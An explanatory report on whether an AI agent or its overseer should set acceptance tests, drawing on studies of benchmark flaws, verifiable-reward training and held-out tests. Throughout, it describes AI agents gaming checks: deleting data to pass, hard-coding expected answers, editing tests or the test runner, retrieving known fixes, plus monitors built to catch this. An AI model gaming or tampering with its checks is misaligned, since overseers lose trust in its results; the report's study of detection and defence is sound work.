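# Who should choose the acceptance test: the agent doing the work or its overseer

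## What an acceptance test is and what there is to decide about it

An acceptance test is a check whose result determines whether work counts as done. A bank might run one on new software before paying the supplier. Innolution's glossary entry *acceptance test* quotes the definition in the engineering standard IEEE 610, where the purpose is to let the customer or another authorized party determine whether to accept the system.

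The agent does the work. It is usually an AI system, though a supplier under contract is in much the same position. The overseer accepts or rejects the work, and may be a person or a system acting for one. Extreme Programming, a style of software development built on short cycles and constant testing, has the overseer choose the test. In *Essential XP*, Ron Jeffries writes that the customer tells the programmers what she wants "by telling them how she will confirm" that they have done it.

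AI agents make this less obvious, because an agent can write a test as easily as a program and may know the program better than the person who asked for it. An agent that picks its own test can pick one that is easy to pass. An overseer who sets the test before seeing any of the work can reject good work or forget to check what mattered.

### The duplicate customers

Suppose a shop keeps its customers in a database, and some appear twice because they forgot a password and registered again. The owner asks an AI agent to remove the duplicates. She wants one row for each real customer, with nobody missing and every past order still attached to the right person. That is a specification, a statement of what the work should do. A test checks only some of what the specification implies.

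The owner might require that no two rows share an email address. This test takes one database query and catches an agent that has missed most of the duplicates. But an agent can also pass by deleting both copies of every suspected duplicate, which removes the customers who registered twice, along with their orders. The test also fails an agent that rightly keeps separate rows for a married couple who share an email address, since they are two customers.

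If the agent chose the test, it might instead check that the script runs without error. Almost every serious attempt would pass that test, but so would a script that does nothing.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from people who evolve programs by computer, describes a case much like the mass deletion. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, a system that repairs faulty code by trial and error, on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers that could be out of order.

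### Measure, pass mark and evidence

The owner's test has a measure, a pass mark and a way of gathering evidence, and people can disagree about each one separately. Her measure is the number of pairs of rows that share an email address, and her pass mark is zero. The evidence could be, for example, a query that she runs on the live database or a log file in which the agent reports its own count. She could keep the measure but allow five shared addresses, to leave room for couples. She could also keep the measure and the pass mark but accept the log file instead of the query, which would make the test much weaker without changing its wording.

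Professional testers make a similar distinction between acceptance criteria and test cases. *Certified Tester Specialist Syllabus Foundation Level Acceptance Testing* (Legeard, Denoo and colleagues, 2019) defines an acceptance criterion as a measurable statement that is either true or false, and acceptance test cases as specifying how to verify it. The criterion covers the measure and the pass mark, and the test cases cover the evidence. According to the syllabus, vague criteria leave testers guessing what the customer expects, which leads to flawed tests. *Subpart 37.6* of the US federal procurement rules likewise calls for measurable standards and a method of assessing the contractor against them.

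An engineer at the AI company Anthropic had to make all of these decisions when he built a system of AI agents that write whole applications. The measures were product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a round of work failed if it fell below the threshold for any of them. The evidence came from a second AI agent, which clicked through the running application as a user would, because applications from earlier versions of the system had often looked impressive but broken in use. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls for more written evidence, in a pack that contains the acceptance test results matched to clauses of the specification, the output of automated checks, and a short explanation of the design.

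### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept is bad work that passes the test, and a false reject is good work that fails it. Suppose 100 shops each give the duplicates job to an agent, and someone later goes through every database by hand and finds that 60 agents did good work and 40 did bad work. With invented numbers, the two tests might compare like this:

| | Passes "no shared email" | Fails "no shared email" | Passes "runs without error" | Fails "runs without error" |
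|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work (60) | 48 | 12 (false rejects) | 60 | 0 |
| Bad work (40) | 10 (false accepts) | 30 | 38 (false accepts) | 2 |

The 12 false rejects come from shops where couples share an address. Of the 10 false accepts, perhaps six came from agents that deleted every suspect row and four from agents that missed customers registered under two addresses. The email test therefore has a false accept rate of 10 in 40, or 25%, and a false reject rate of 12 in 60, or 20%. The agent's own test passes all of the good work, but also 95% of the bad work.

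Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic checks in AI training, combine the two rates into one number. They write ρ⁺ for the false accept rate and ρ⁻ for the false reject rate, and define

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is the gap between how often good work passes and how often bad work passes. For the email test it is 1 − 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.55, and for "runs without error" it is 0.05. When J is zero, passing gives no information about quality. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that whether a check errs toward passing bad work or failing good work depends on what it checks and who built it, which is one reason to care who writes the test.

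J doesn't measure whether an agent can exploit a test's errors. If a faulty query passed one bad database in four at random, an agent couldn't exploit that. But deleting every suspect row passes every time, so an agent that finds this trick can repeat it. Gupta and Joshi describe an error as exploitable when a system in training can trigger a false accept often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

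### When the test becomes the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. A rule called the reward function gives each attempt a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If it got points for capturing pieces instead, it could learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

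In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic test. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training a family of open language models, introduced the term. Earlier methods took the reward from a second model that had learned to predict which answers people prefer. The *Tulu 3* team replaced that model with a function that gives a reward of 10 if a check finds the answer correct and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used the same idea on a large scale. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format so that a program could check it. For competition programming, a compiler could run the model's code against predefined test cases. The company did not use learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during training.

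Such a test directly steers what a model learns. In DeepSeek's method, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that in the duplicates job, passing the email test earns a reward of 1 and 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt scores about +1.7 and each failing attempt about −0.6. If three of the four passing attempts merged the rows properly and the fourth deleted every suspect row, all four get the same score, and training makes all four more likely. The result is worse if the shop's customers include a couple who share one email address, because attempts that keep both people score −0.6, while an attempt that merges them into one customer can score +1.7.

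Reward hacking means scoring well on the test without doing what the overseer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of this and closely related behavior. In one, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block upside down instead. The learning algorithm worked, since it is meant to find high reward, but the reward left out most of what stacking means. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, a group that trains AI models, treats reward hacking as a special case of the false accept. An ordinary false accept results passively from a gap in the test, while a hacking agent actively exploits something, such as internet access that lets it look up the known solution.

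None of this requires training. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes the same structure in everyday use, where a person writes only part of their intention into a prompt and gets work that satisfies the prompt exactly as written. The shop owner left out "and don't lose anybody" because it didn't occur to her that she had to write it.

### Tests an agent writes to find its own bugs

Agents also write many tests that don't determine whether their work is accepted. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines runs by six AI models from late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Only the benchmark's own tests determine whether a problem counts as solved. The models used the test files they wrote largely to observe the program. On the problems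 Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files had about four statements that print a value for every one that checks a condition. Writing more tests was also not associated with solving more problems. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

In the shop, an agent might print fifty suspect pairs to see whether its matching rule confuses fathers with sons of the same name. A rough test is fine for that purpose, since nobody accepts the work because of it. The same test becomes an acceptance test once the owner reads "all tests pass" and closes the ticket, and the owner can easily do this without noticing that the test's purpose has changed. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent and what "collaboration" means* (2026) reports that several experienced programmers tell their agents to test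 the work at the end, though one of them, Simon Willison, also insists on seeing the code work for himself.

### Five powers

"Choosing the test" can mean proposing it, approving it, seeing it in advance, running it or changing it later, and different parties can hold these powers.

Whoever proposes a test writes the first draft, which counts only once it is approved. In Anthropic's application-building system, the agent that writes the code proposes what it will build and how to verify success before each round. A second agent reviews the proposal, and the two go back and forth until they agree, before any coding starts. This report calls an arrangement propose-and-approve when the agent drafts the test and the overseer accepts, edits or refuses it before work begins. In government contracting, *37.603 Performance standards* similarly requires US agencies to evaluate the standards that bidders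 propose.

An agent can see a test in advance without having any say over it. A held-out test is one that the agent cannot see while it works. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software from incomplete client requests, uses both visible and held-out tests. The coding agent may run the public checks, but its instructions forbid it to use the private evaluation files. InformIT's *Using Acceptance Tests in Extreme Programming* tells customers that a project will go faster if programmers have the tests by the middle of each work cycle, because the tests show them what to build. Seeing the tests also reveals what will not be checked, so an agent that knows the owner will query only email addresses can ignore phone numbers.

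A grader is the program, model or person that applies the test to a piece of work. Whoever runs the test controls much of the evidence. In Extreme Programming the customer defines the tests, but Jeffries says the programmers usually implement them and then show them running, so the agent's side produces the evidence for a test that the overseer chose. Overseers who run the test themselves may still check the results carelessly. InformIT warns customers against supplying the inputs and then judging the output by eye, because wrong numbers easily look right, and recommends working out the expected answers first.

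Changing the test after work has begun can be proper, as when the owner learns about the couples and amends her rule. But the agent can also change the test by editing the file that contains it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume an agent's actions cannot affect the statement of its task. This assumption holds in a sealed simulator, but a reward function in the real world sits on a computer that the agent may be able to reach. They call an agent's interference with it reward tampering, and the Qwen Team includes edits to the tests among the shortcuts it looks for in training.

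A third party can also hold some of these powers. The overseer may have a separate model write the tests, so that neither the agent nor the overseer drafts them. Somebody then has to check the tests, and a reference solution (a trusted piece of finished work) is useful for that. When the Qwen Team builds automatic checks from past software repairs, each check has to fail on the faulty code and pass on the code with the known fix. The shop owner could do the same with a small database that she has already cleaned by hand. If it contained a couple who shared an email address, it would fail her email test, and she would find out that the test was wrong before any agent started work.

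Most practice falls into four arrangements. The powers usually lie as follows, although any one of them can move without the others.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who approves | Does the agent see it in advance? | Who runs it | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer fixes the test | Overseer | Overseer | All, part or none of it, as the overseer decides | Overseer's grader | Overseer |
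| Agent writes the test | Agent | Agent, unless the overseer steps in | Yes | Agent | Agent |
| Agent proposes, overseer approves | Agent | Overseer | Yes, unless the overseer adds held-out checks | Overseer's grader, or the agent with the overseer checking | Either may ask, but the overseer must agree |
| Separate model writes the test | Separate model | Overseer, sometimes only by way of a reference solution | Only if the overseer shows it | Overseer's grader | Overseer, who may have the model rewrite it |

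## Tests the overseer fixes in advance, and how often they are wrong

Most tests set in advance for coding agents come from past repairs to open-source software. Somebody reports a fault in a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in a post called an issue. A developer answers with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests alongside the fix. If the project accepts the change, anyone can later give an AI agent the issue and the faulty code, and check its answer with the developer's tests. But the developer wrote those tests to check one fix, and an agent may repair the fault in a different way.

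### From a code change to a reward

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, describe how the Qwen Team makes such tasks in bulk:

1. Collect pull requests. The team started with about 33 million from 2021 to 2025, removed those that were very large or had no tests, favored those linked to an issue, and kept about a million.
2. Separate the fix from the tests. A language model sorts the edits in each pull request into the two groups.
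3. Build the grader. An AI agent installs the project, adds the tests and writes a script that ends in a pass or a fail.
4. Run the script on both versions of the project. It has to fail on the faulty code and pass on the fixed code. If it doesn't, the agent revises the script and tries again.
5. Use the result as the reward. An agent in training gets the issue and the faulty code and writes its own patch, meaning a set of edits. It earns the reward if the script passes.

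In a trial, the retries raised the share of pull requests that yielded a working task from 82.6% to 94%. The whole process produced 807,693 tasks.

Running the script on both versions shows that it gives different results for those two programs. It doesn't show what result the script will give for a third, and every patch an agent writes creates a third. The shop owner would have the same problem if she tried her email query on the original database and on one clean copy. The original would fail and the clean copy would pass, but she still wouldn't know that a copy with every suspect row deleted would also pass.

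In an extreme case, some of the agents building the Qwen Team's graders wrote scripts that searched the source code for the text of the developer's fix and never ran the program. Such a script separates the two versions perfectly, but it fails every correct fix with different wording and passes a broken program that contains the right text. Chen and colleagues added a second model to catch these scripts. In their trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a script that separated the versions 85% of the time, but 78% once they excluded the text searches.

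### Whether the test matches the request

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team asks whether each task's instruction is clear enough for an engineer to make a sensible attempt, and whether the tests match the instruction. Some tasks fail badly on both counts. One instruction is only the words "do-while loop", but the tests also require support for an unrelated operator. Another refers the reader to a private Slack channel for the details. A third asks for code to delete a dataset, and its test passes only if the output message reproduces the original developer's typo.

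There are too many tasks, hundreds of thousands, for people to search by hand for cases like these, so the team built an automatic judge. This AI agent explores the project, runs commands, reads the tests and answers both questions. The team compared its answers with human labels. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that the humans agreed with, and recall is the share of the tasks humans labeled clear or matching that the judge also found.

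| What the judge had to work with | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching test: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Task, project and tests | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| The same, plus worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| The same, plus worked examples and the developer's fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

The judge is good at recognizing clear instructions but much worse at telling whether tests match them. Even when it was given the developer's fix, about a quarter of the tests it approved as matching did not match. It has to work out what a set of tests checks, and the mismatches are often subtle.

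Filtering with this imperfect judge still helped. When the team trained one of its smaller models with and without the filter, the filtered run did better on two sets of coding problems, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. The judge also found far more bad tasks among those a model never solved. An overseer who sees an agent fail the same task every time might therefore want to check the test before concluding that the task is hard.

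### Good fixes that fail

The fixed tests in SWE-bench Verified should have been among the most reliable. OpenAI made the benchmark in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the 500 that seemed fair. Companies then used it for well over a year to compare their models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the developer's own solution, and in another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned.

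In one problem, the issue is a request for a diagram tool to show Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developer happened to create and the issue does not mention. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs. Another problem comes from a pull request that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, all of which are tested even though the description covers only one.

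The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the full 500, and OpenAI did not audit the rest. But those 82 matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the remaining failures.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. For some problems, every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. This makes an overly strict test worse, because an agent that has memorized the developer's solution can meet requirements that an agent working only from the issue could not guess. In one problem, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added a parameter with that name.

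OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are also broken, some with tests that are too strict and others with tests that are too weak.

In these audits, people read the tests and judged what they might reject. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, went further and reran old patches. They first had two AI models flag problems whose tests require something the issue doesn't specify, and these made up 23% of SWE-bench Verified. One flagged issue is a request to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0", so a fix that returns what the user typed would fail. A model then loosened the flagged tests, and Aggarwal and Hu reran 2,186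 patches that had failed only the tests written for the fix. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests.

Loosening any test lets more patches pass, including bad ones. To account for this, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches on those problems then passed. Many of these appeared to be incomplete fixes. The 61% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the good work that the flagged tests rejected.

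False rejects are easy to overlook because they look like an agent's mistakes. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study in which agents rebuild old software, found 28 defects in its own graders; 24 made the graders reject good work and two made them accept bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

### What false rejects do to training

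A false reject in a benchmark gives a model a lower score than it deserves, and in training it can also change what the model learns. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, examined SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks. Two AI models looked in each test for demands that the issue did not support. They then wrote a reasonable alternative fix and ran the test on it. A test counted as faulty only if it rejected that fix. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a faulty test. The models still had to decide which alternative fixes were reasonable. When two of the researchers checked 45 of the disputed demands without knowing the models' verdicts, both agreed with the models on 33.

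One of these tasks asks for a warning when people use an outdated input format, without giving any wording. The hidden test requires the original developer's sentence word for word. All eight training attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. Under DeepSeek's scoring method, training would make those two attempts more likely and the other six less likely, so the model would learn to reproduce the sentence.

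Dropping every task that the model never solves saves computing time but leaves in place the faulty tests that influence the model, like the one about the warning. Among the original tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 74% of the never-solved ones had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those that the model sometimes solved. But the model learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts get zero, because every score then equals the group's average.

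Zhang and colleagues checked this by training the same small model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times on each set. Training on audited tasks, matched in difficulty to the originals, gave scores 2.4 points higher than training on the originals on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Leaving out only the never-solved tasks gave no average improvement over the originals. The pass rate is therefore a poor substitute for having somebody inspect the tests.

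### Passing changes that need more work

In August 2025 METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, published an early study of what passing tests can miss. Its researchers gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that the projects could not accept any of the 15 as they stood. They estimated that the four passing changes needed another 26 minutes of work on average, for tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its core function.

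Four passing changes are a small sample, and the people who judged them did not run the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improves on both points. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the results so that 68% approval counts as a full score, and a model with 34% approval would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points below the scores from the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

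Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code, so they are clear false accepts. Others worked but were badly written, and whether those count as false accepts depends on what the overseer wanted. A shop owner who needs her database cleaned once may not care how the script is written, but a maintainer who will work on the code for ten years does. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and try again. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

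METR also looked for patches that the tests had wrongly rejected. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found such a patch in only one. The difference from OpenAI's audit partly reflects what each study checked. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing and asked whether the tests could reject a working solution. METR asked whether maintainers would accept particular patches, and a patch that works can still fall short of their standards.

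Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests on their audited tasks and found that 26% broke something that had worked before. One ignored an option that the old code had handled correctly. They counted a patch as wrong only when they could run a script that exposed the damage, so the true share is probably higher. The 26% is a share of the patches that passed, so it is not the false accept rate. Aggarwal and Hu report a similar figure from SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. Those tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the 30 leading entries.

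Zhang and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the bad patches that had been passing, but training a model on the result did not clearly change its final scores. The benchmarks behind those scores also have weak tests, so they could have missed a real improvement.

### When a model writes the overseer's test

Developers wrote most of the tests in the examples so far, but that is becoming less typical. In SWE-Universe, the building agent may write a new test when the developer's tests are awkward to run. In *daVinci-Env* (2026), another system for building tasks, an agent adds tests for situations the original pull request did not cover.

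*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates training tasks without using pull requests. An agent picks a feature of a finished program, removes the code for it, and writes a description of what is missing. To write the tests, an agent runs the original program on various inputs and records the results. A review then removes any check that the description does not support, such as one for the exact wording of an error message. After that, the tests stay fixed, and the agent in training cannot see them.

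Ye and colleagues run each candidate test six times, twice on the program with the gap and four times on the original. One agent looks for leaked answers, and another compares the test results with its own reading of several attempted solutions. Finally, they keep only the tasks that a strong model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, which left 5,545 tasks. On all three sets of problems they compared, a model trained on 3,000 of these tasks did better than one trained on about 8,000 unfiltered tasks. On the DeepSWE benchmark, it solved 19.1%, against about 17.1% for the other model. The comparison doesn't show which checks made the difference.

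The overseer chose these tests only in a loose sense. People at Xiaomi, the company behind CodeMidas, chose the procedure and the rules for rejecting a test, but the procedure doesn't require a person to read any individual test. A separate model writes each test, and the overseer approves it by way of a reference solution. The agent in training has no say, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but the two models may not be fully independent. At the Qwen Team, one Qwen model builds the graders and another trains on them, and two models from the same family might misread an issue in the same way.

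With a pull request, somebody wanted a fault fixed, so one can ask whether the test matches what they wanted. CodeMidas also has no such person to check the tests against. It derives the description and the tests from the same code, which makes them more likely to agree with each other. But the expected answers come from the original program, so if it has a bug that the checks miss, a solution will have to reproduce the bug to pass.

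### Why fix the test early anyway

Even with error rates like these, an overseer can save effort by fixing tests in advance instead of judging the work when it arrives. METR notes that automatic tests run quickly, need no human reviewer and can be reused on the next system. Most of the effort goes into getting them right. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 tasks that an AI audit had flagged, about two hours on each. When they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's fix had to solve the task from the new text and pass the hidden tests.

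That effort left 642 tasks, which Dan and colleagues used to compare 11 AI systems. Reading all 7,062 results by hand, at ten minutes each, would have taken almost 1,200 hours, and the next system would have added 107 hours. The repairs also show that an overseer can often correct a false reject without changing the test. In 119 tasks, the main repair was to state a requirement that the tests already enforced. The best system, Claude Opus 5, then solved 99.4% of the tasks.

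A fixed test also holds every agent to the same standard. If two agents each wrote their own test and both passed, the overseer couldn't tell which had done better. METR considers benchmarks useful for comparing models despite their faults, but the comparison is only as fair as the test. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that if every patch that passed their loosened tests counted as a success, 28 of the 30 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified would change rank, some by up to ten places.

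The best argument for having the overseer fix the test in advance is that the test is then independent of the agent doing the work. An agent that believes each email address belongs to one customer will merge the records of a married couple who share an address. If it also writes the test, it will probably check that no address appears twice, and the test will pass because it contains the same mistake as the work. The open-source developers wrote theirs before any agent attempted the task, so an agent's misunderstanding could not have affected the tests.

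Tests that an overseer fixes in advance also contain mistakes, but other people can find them because the tests stay the same while many agents attempt them. Aggarwal and Hu could rerun 2,186 old patches only because all of them had been run against the same tests. The Qwen Team argues that any fixed grader eventually stops being useful as models improve. To notice when this has happened, an overseer needs a record of how different agents did on the same test.

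## How agents game a test that was fixed for them

An overseer who fixes the test stops the agent from picking an easy one, but the agent can still find out what passes and produce that, whether or not it is what the overseer wanted. Coding agents usually run the tests they can see, edit the program where it fails, and run the tests again. Suppose the shop owner's agent can run her email query. Its first script leaves 14 pairs of rows with a shared address. It changes its matching rule, which leaves three pairs, and then deletes those six rows to reach zero. The agent never planned to cheat, but the owner has lost her records of at least three customers.

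### The gap between visible and held-out tests

An overseer can measure this kind of failure by keeping some tests back. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) does this for 30 programming tasks, whose reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 lines for the core of an operating system. The agent gets a specification in ordinary language and an average of 59 visible tests per task, each checking one feature. It never sees the held-out tests, an average of 93 per task, which combine the same features.

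One task is to build a database. Separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows, and filter the groups. A held-out test might ask for all three in one query. The held-out tests add no requirements to the specification, and the reference solution passes both sets, so an agent that built what the specification describes should pass both too. Zhao and colleagues define the gap as

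Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests. One agent's database passed all of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points.

All of the models passed nearly all of the visible tests, so those scores were little help in telling which had built a working system. The gap grew with the size of the program. Its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation, because some short programs have features that interact awkwardly and some long ones divide neatly into parts. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, had larger gaps,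 though the gap appeared in even the strongest models.

Letting agents work longer did not reliably close the gap. In the same team's earlier study of agents speeding up code for graphics chips, the visible measure improved more often than real performance did, by 26.4 points after 10 rounds of edits and 57.8 points after 100.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, but most of it comes from pieces of code that don't work together. Agents often wrote separate code for each database feature. Each piece passed its own test, then failed when a query needed it to share information with the others. Deliberate exploits were rare. In the most extreme one, an agent was asked to write a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run. It instead stored the answers to the visible tests and looked them up, passing 97% of the visible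 tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run discarded that version because the overseer's rule was to keep the one with the higher visible score.

Close human supervision doesn't remove the gap either. Under continuous supervision, Anthropic's Claude developed a 186,000-line compiler against a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs it should have rejected. Nobody had noticed this flaw because the standard collection checks only that valid programs run correctly.

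The gap can also make bad work look good. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so an overseer should look at the held-out score as well.

### When held-out tests add little

In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) were less impressed by held-out tests. They gave agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent worked in a folder with the visible test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit both. Gabor and colleagues withheld a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. They also had language models read the finished programs, and reviewed by hand everything that any method flagged.

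Three commercial coding agents together wrote 14 programs that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven were cheats, and three used rules of thumb that happened to fit the visible cases. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other programs, written by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, passed the held-out tests because their rules of thumb fitted those cases too.

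A model reading the code did better. On problems with fair tests, GPT-5 missed no known cheat and raised one false alarm. But the comparison includes only 12 cheats, and people checked only some of the programs that no method had flagged, so they could have missed a cheat that got past every method.

Cheating was much more common where the tests were wrong. On nine problems, the tests rejected valid answers or, in some cases, contradicted the problem statement. One of these problems has many correct answers, but its test accepts only the pair 20250126 and 1, which an agent could hardly produce without copying it from the test file. OpenAI's Codex wrote the expected answers into its program on four of these nine problems, compared with one of the other 145. The sample of nine is small, but the difference is large, so a test that rejects good work can also push an agent toward cheating.

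### Why the two studies disagree

The main reason is that the held-out tests differed in kind. Gabor and colleagues drew their held-out tests at random from the same set of cases as the visible tests, so a program that passed the visible tests for a bad reason would often pass the held-out ones for the same reason. SpecBench's held-out tests check how features work together, which its visible tests do not check.

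The shop owner could let the agent run her email query on customers from A to M and keep N to Z for herself, but an agent that deletes every suspect row would pass both halves. She could instead pick ten people she knows registered twice and check that each still has one row with all their orders, which would catch the deletion.

The two studies also used programs of very different lengths. A contest solution is short enough for a model to read and judge as a whole. Gabor and colleagues expect large projects to be harder to judge, and they cite another benchmark on which model judges did much worse with changes to real software than with contest problems. An overseer may not be able to rely on a model to judge a 50,000-line compiler by reading it, but can still run 299 held-out tests on it, as SpecBench does.

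Gabor and colleagues were looking for cheating, so they counted the four honest failures as false alarms. But those programs were too slow or gave a wrong answer, so an overseer deciding whether to accept the work should reject them, as the held-out tests did. Held-out tests are therefore better for deciding whether to accept a program than for showing whether the agent cheated.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in ordinary tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Cheats can then be counted without relying on a reader to spot them. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but it can't measure how often agents find loopholes that nobody planted.

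### Watching how the agent works

A held-out test checks only the finished work. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team also checked the record of how the work was produced. The team looked for suspect behavior in one model's attempts at training tasks and compared each kind of behavior with the attempts' pass rate.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
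| Fitting the patch to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Shaping the patch around the grader | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Looking for a fix outside the project | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the known solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Attempts with most of these behaviors passed less often than average. One reason may be that the team had already closed some loopholes, for example by removing later versions of the code from each project's history. Agents may also try these behaviors mainly when they are stuck, so the table doesn't show that tampering lowered their chances. Attempts that retrieved the known solution passed clearly more often, although the overall correlation was weak, at about 0.05. Cleaning up the task in advance can't fully prevent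 this retrieval, since the agent finds the solution by searching for it itself.

The team therefore added a monitor to training. It compares the log of each attempt, including the commands, the network connections and the files the agent opened, with a list of risky patterns. If it finds a match, the training program reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer inspects a sample of recent attempts, and any new shortcut that keeps appearing goes on the list.

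On average across three versions of SWE-bench, the model trained without the monitor used a listed shortcut to pass the tests in 28.57% of attempts, compared with 0.56% for the model trained with it. Clean solutions, which passed without a listed shortcut, rose from 40.22% to 60.53% with the monitor. The total pass rate was about 69% without the monitor and 61% with it, so an overseer who saw only the test results would have wrongly chosen the model trained without the monitor.

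The same monitor set the penalties and sorted the results, so these numbers are less certain than they look. If the model had learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, its solutions would have counted as clean. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a similar monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

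### Making the grader harder to fool

Overseers can also design the grader on the assumption that the agent may write code to fool it. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) did this in *Multi-step SWE* for 69 long tasks. In each task, an agent makes 5 to 15 large changes to the same software, building on its own earlier code.

In some tasks, the agent must make a program faster. The grader creates new inputs when it runs, using one set to check the answers and another to measure the speed. In an early version of one test, a program that stored its earlier answers appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, while the legitimate reference solution ran 38 times faster. Changing the inputs on every timed call fixed this.

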